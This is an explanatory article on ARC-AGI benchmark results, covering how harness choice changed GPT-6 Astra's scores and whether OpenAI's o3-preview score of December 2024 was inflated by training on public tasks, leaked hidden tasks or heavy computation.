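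OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it tested only the public games. But in September 2026, ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it ran OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

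| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest effort setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

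ARC Prize publishes both results because they measure different things. The standard harness tests all models through the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with. The adapter tests what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. OpenAI prefers the adapter because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use the same features. These features are general and weren't designed to win ARC games, so the 99.9% result isn't a sign of overfitting in the harness.

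Astra's 99.9% can't fairly be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports made this comparison, including one in Constantin's own outlet. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score, so the article's title gives the model too little credit.

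Comparing scores from different harnesses can also falsely suggest overfitting. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games in OpenAI's test, which used a different harness, and 7.8% on the semi-private games in the official test. The gap of about 30 points is twice the limit for ARC-AGI-3. With the standard harness on both sets, the gap is 5.5 points.

The latest results show the same split. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, 81.2%, but looks like the worst of the three if that score is compared with the others' adapter scores. The adapter scores are also now so high that the gap between public and semi-private scores reveals very little, because a model that scores 100% on the semi-private games can't do better on the public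 ones, however much it was trained on them.

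## OpenAI's o3 score of December 2024

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released, and ARC Prize presented the model's ARC-AGI-1 results at the same event. o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private evaluation set, and 87.5% with far more computation. The previous best score was 53.6%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the result "a genuine breakthrough". Critics soon asked how much of it came from training on ARC tasks and how much from computing power.

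In April 2025, OpenAI released a different model under the name o3, so ARC Prize now calls the December version o3-preview.

### The test and its scores

ARC Prize ran o3-preview on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. OpenAI chose two settings, one with 6 samples per task and the other with 1,024. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell interprets a sample as a separate request with the same prompt, after which the most common answer is used as the final answer.

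| Samples per task | Public evaluation set | Semi-private evaluation set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7.1 |
| 1,024 | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4.0 |

The semi-private scores aren't whole numbers because some of the 100 tasks have more than one test grid.

On the semi-private tasks, a sample averaged about 56,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) at both settings, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. ARC Prize also lists 1,024 samples for the public tasks, but the token count it reports for that run is only about half what 1,024 samples should have needed. If the model used less computation on the public tasks, a full run might have scored a little higher and widened the 4-point gap.

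The 87.5% score was above the 85% target for ARC Prize's $600,000 grand prize, but o3-preview could not compete for it. The prize required an offline run on the private evaluation set, and o3-preview ran only on OpenAI's servers. The leaderboard for commercial models, where o3-preview qualified, carried no prizes.

### What the gaps can rule out

The standard errors of the two gaps, treating each set as a random draw of tasks, are

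```
6 samples:      √(0.757 × 0.243 / 100  +  0.828 × 0.172 / 400)  ≈  0.047
1,024 samples:  √(0.875 × 0.125 / 100  +  0.915 × 0.085 / 400)  ≈  0.036
```

or 4.7 and 3.6 points. Allowing two standard errors either way, the true gap is between about −2 and 16 points with 6 samples, and between about −3 and 11 points with 1,024. A gap like icecuber's 22 points is therefore very unlikely. Both ranges include zero, and both also fit a model that gained nothing from exposure and simply found the public tasks a few points easier.

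o3's scores don't rule out a moderate boost from having seen public evaluation tasks. If the public tasks were 3 points easier and exposure added another 8, the true gap would be 11 points, and chance could easily have reduced the observed gap to 7. The gap at 1,024 samples is even less informative because both scores are close to 100%.

Both gaps are within the 10-point limit. Chollet and colleagues had already set out this limit in their report on the 2024 competition, but they still listed Akyürek's entry, whose gap was wider.

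The model's mistakes are better evidence against memorised answers than the gaps are. A model that had memorised the answers to all the public evaluation tasks would have scored close to 100%, but o3-preview failed about 17% of them with 6 samples and 8.5% with 1,024.

### Training on ARC tasks

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks. The gaps can't show how much this helped because it would have raised both scores, as would other domain-specific overfitting.

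The post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* argues that this training turned a test of adapting to new problems into one of applying learned rules. Its author suspects that most of the score came from the ARC data, because OpenAI would otherwise have published the result of a version not trained on it. Commenters pointed out that the public training set exists to be trained on, and that earlier record-holders had trained far more heavily on ARC. The author apologised for the word "cheating" but maintained that o3-preview's score should not be compared with those of models without such training.

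The author's point about the comparison is valid, even though the replies are right about the rules. GPT-4o scored 5% on the same tasks and, as far as anyone has disclosed, was not deliberately trained on ARC. Training on the 300 tasks may therefore explain some of the improvement from 5% to o3's 75.7%, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. According to Chollet and colleagues, MindsAI trained its 2024 entry on the public evaluation set and on artificial tasks, and it still scored only 55.5% on the private set. That model had to be small enough for the contest machine, though, so it might have learned less from each task.

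OpenAI staff said that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the final model had no further training specific to ARC. Chollet said that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated artificial ARC tasks to raise the score. Neither statement explains how OpenAI used the 300 tasks. A model would probably learn less from reading them as text than from repeatedly attempting them and being rewarded for correct answers. Testing a version of o3 trained without the ARC tasks would have shown how much they mattered, but ARC Prize said in December that it had not tested one and has published no such test since.

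The description of the training data also changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) says that o3-preview's training included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", without mentioning the training set. If this means 75% of the 800 public tasks, or 600, then at least 200 would be from the public evaluation set, because the training set has only 400. The public scores would then partly reflect tasks the model had trained on, so the gaps between public and semi-private scores would be of little use as a check. The semi-private scores would still come from unpublished tasks.

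The December wording is probably the accurate one. If o3-preview had trained on 200 public evaluation tasks, memorized all the answers, and done as well on the other 200 as on the semi-private tasks, it would have scored about 88% with 6 samples, not 82.8%. The expected score should be even higher because the public tasks are easier. This is only moderate evidence, since chance could account for some of the difference and a model doesn't memorize everything it trains on. But Mitchell also gives the figure as 300 of the 400 training tasks, and the April wording reads like a loose summary of the same disclosure.

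### Whether OpenAI had already received the hidden tasks

By December 2024, ARC Prize had sent the semi-private tasks through OpenAI's interface at least four times. It tested GPT-4o and Greenblatt's GPT-4o method around the middle of the year. In September, ARC Prize tested o1-preview and o1-mini, according to its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). If OpenAI had stored those requests, it would have had enough information to work out the answers.

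ARC Prize's current policy requires zero data retention from every provider but doesn't include the date the requirement began. Its September and December posts on OpenAI's models don't mention a retention agreement. An unannounced agreement may have covered the 2024 tests, but outsiders can't assume so. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that the set "suffers from a risk of leakage" because of its exposure to commercial models. They did not report a leak, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI kept the tasks or trained on them.

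The scores also make a large leak unlikely. If leaked tasks had added 20 points to o3-preview's semi-private score with 6 samples, it would have scored about 56% without them, 27 points below its public score. The public tasks were probably not that much easier, so OpenAI would also have had to inflate the public score by training on the public tasks, contrary to what it told ARC Prize. A model that had memorised the hidden answers would gain little from drawing 1,024 samples instead of 6, but o3-preview gained almost 12 points.

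A small leak is much harder to exclude. Five leaked tasks could have raised the score by as much as 5 points without producing an unusual gap. But a leak of that size would not change the main result, since 70.7% would still have been far above the previous best.

### Computing power and cost

Mitchell objected that Chollet's original idea was for intelligent systems to solve new tasks with few resources, and that "solving these tasks by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose". She later withdrew the term "brute-force", because the underlying model guides the attempts instead of trying every possibility. Her point about efficiency still applies, since even with 6 samples, o3-preview used about 335,000 tokens per task. ARC Prize now puts the cost of that at about $27 per task, while a person could be paid roughly $5 to solve one.

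ARC Prize replied that computing power alone could not have produced the result, because nobody could have reached it by spending more on GPT-4. The 6-sample score of 75.7% supports this, since it was 22 points above the previous best. Using 1,024 samples took about 170 times as much computation and raised the score by 11.8 points, to 87.5%. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the higher score. It is separate from contamination, because extra computation can't give a model leaked answers.

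The cost also determined whether a score qualified for the leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had no official price and revised its cost estimates as prices for related models appeared.

| Date of estimate | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost of all 100 semi-private tasks, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $20 | about $2,000 | about $3,000 |
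| March and April 2025 | about $200 | about $20,000 | $20,000 to $30,000 |
| December 2025 | about $27 | $2,680 | $4,560 |

In December 2024, ARC Prize did not publish a cost for the larger setting, only that it used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one. Willison (2024) used that figure in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* to estimate a cost of about $1.15 million for the 400 public tasks. In March 2025, ARC Prize began basing its estimates on the price of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* that the estimate for 1,024 samples then rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The January 2026 version of the ARC-AGI-2 paper by Chollet and colleagues still gives $200 and $20,000 per task, apparently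 from the earlier pricing.

At the March 2025 price, the 75.7% run would have cost twice the limit and should not have qualified. It qualified easily under the estimates before and after that one. The estimates differ only because ARC Prize changed the price it used, since the number of tokens stayed the same. The 87.5% run was over the limit by every estimate.

### Small samples and abstraction

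Mitchell also considers 100 tasks too few for strong conclusions. The standard error of the 87.5% score is about 3.3 points, so o3-preview's true figure could plausibly be between 81% and 94%, and might be below the 85% target. The result still shows that the model was well ahead of earlier systems, because luck in the choice of tasks would very rarely produce a 22-point lead over the previous best. The public scores, from four times as many tasks, are also high.

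Mitchell mainly asked whether o3-preview solved the tasks through the kind of abstraction ARC was meant to measure. A system could find the right grid through patterns that work only in ARC puzzles, without forming a concept it could use elsewhere. She proposed testing such systems on variants of the same tasks and on the same concepts outside ARC, and studying how they explain their answers. Keeping tasks secret can't answer this question, since a system may rely on narrow patterns even when every task is new to it.

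Outsiders could not answer the question from the model's design either, because OpenAI had disclosed little about it. Chollet guessed that o3-preview searched through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with a second model to evaluate them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought o3-preview could be one language model producing text in the ordinary way.

Chollet shared part of Mitchell's doubt, writing that o3-preview was not AGI and still failed "some very easy tasks". Even with 1,024 samples, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, which ARC Prize described as straightforward for people. These failures suggest that it did not solve the puzzles quite as people do, but they do not show that its correct answers came from shallow patterns.

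### The o3 that OpenAI released

In April 2025, ARC Prize tested the released o3 on the same semi-private tasks. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, the model returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only about 60%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* suggests that changes in architecture and training data may explain the drop from the December scores. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC, but other changes could also have lowered the score. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model with less computation available to it, and o3-preview itself had lost almost 12 points when it drew 6 samples instead of 1,024. The released model could also process images, and OpenAI had adapted it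 for chat and other products. The drop therefore doesn't establish that ARC training had inflated the December scores.

ARC Prize thought the released model had probably also been exposed to some of the public tasks indirectly, because they are widely available online. Its lower scores therefore don't show how o3-preview would have scored without training on the 300 tasks.

At high effort, the released o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks, mostly the easier ones. It got 82% of those answers right, which does not confirm the December result because so many of the harder tasks are missing. ARC Prize kept the figure off its leaderboard and asked people not to report it as a score.
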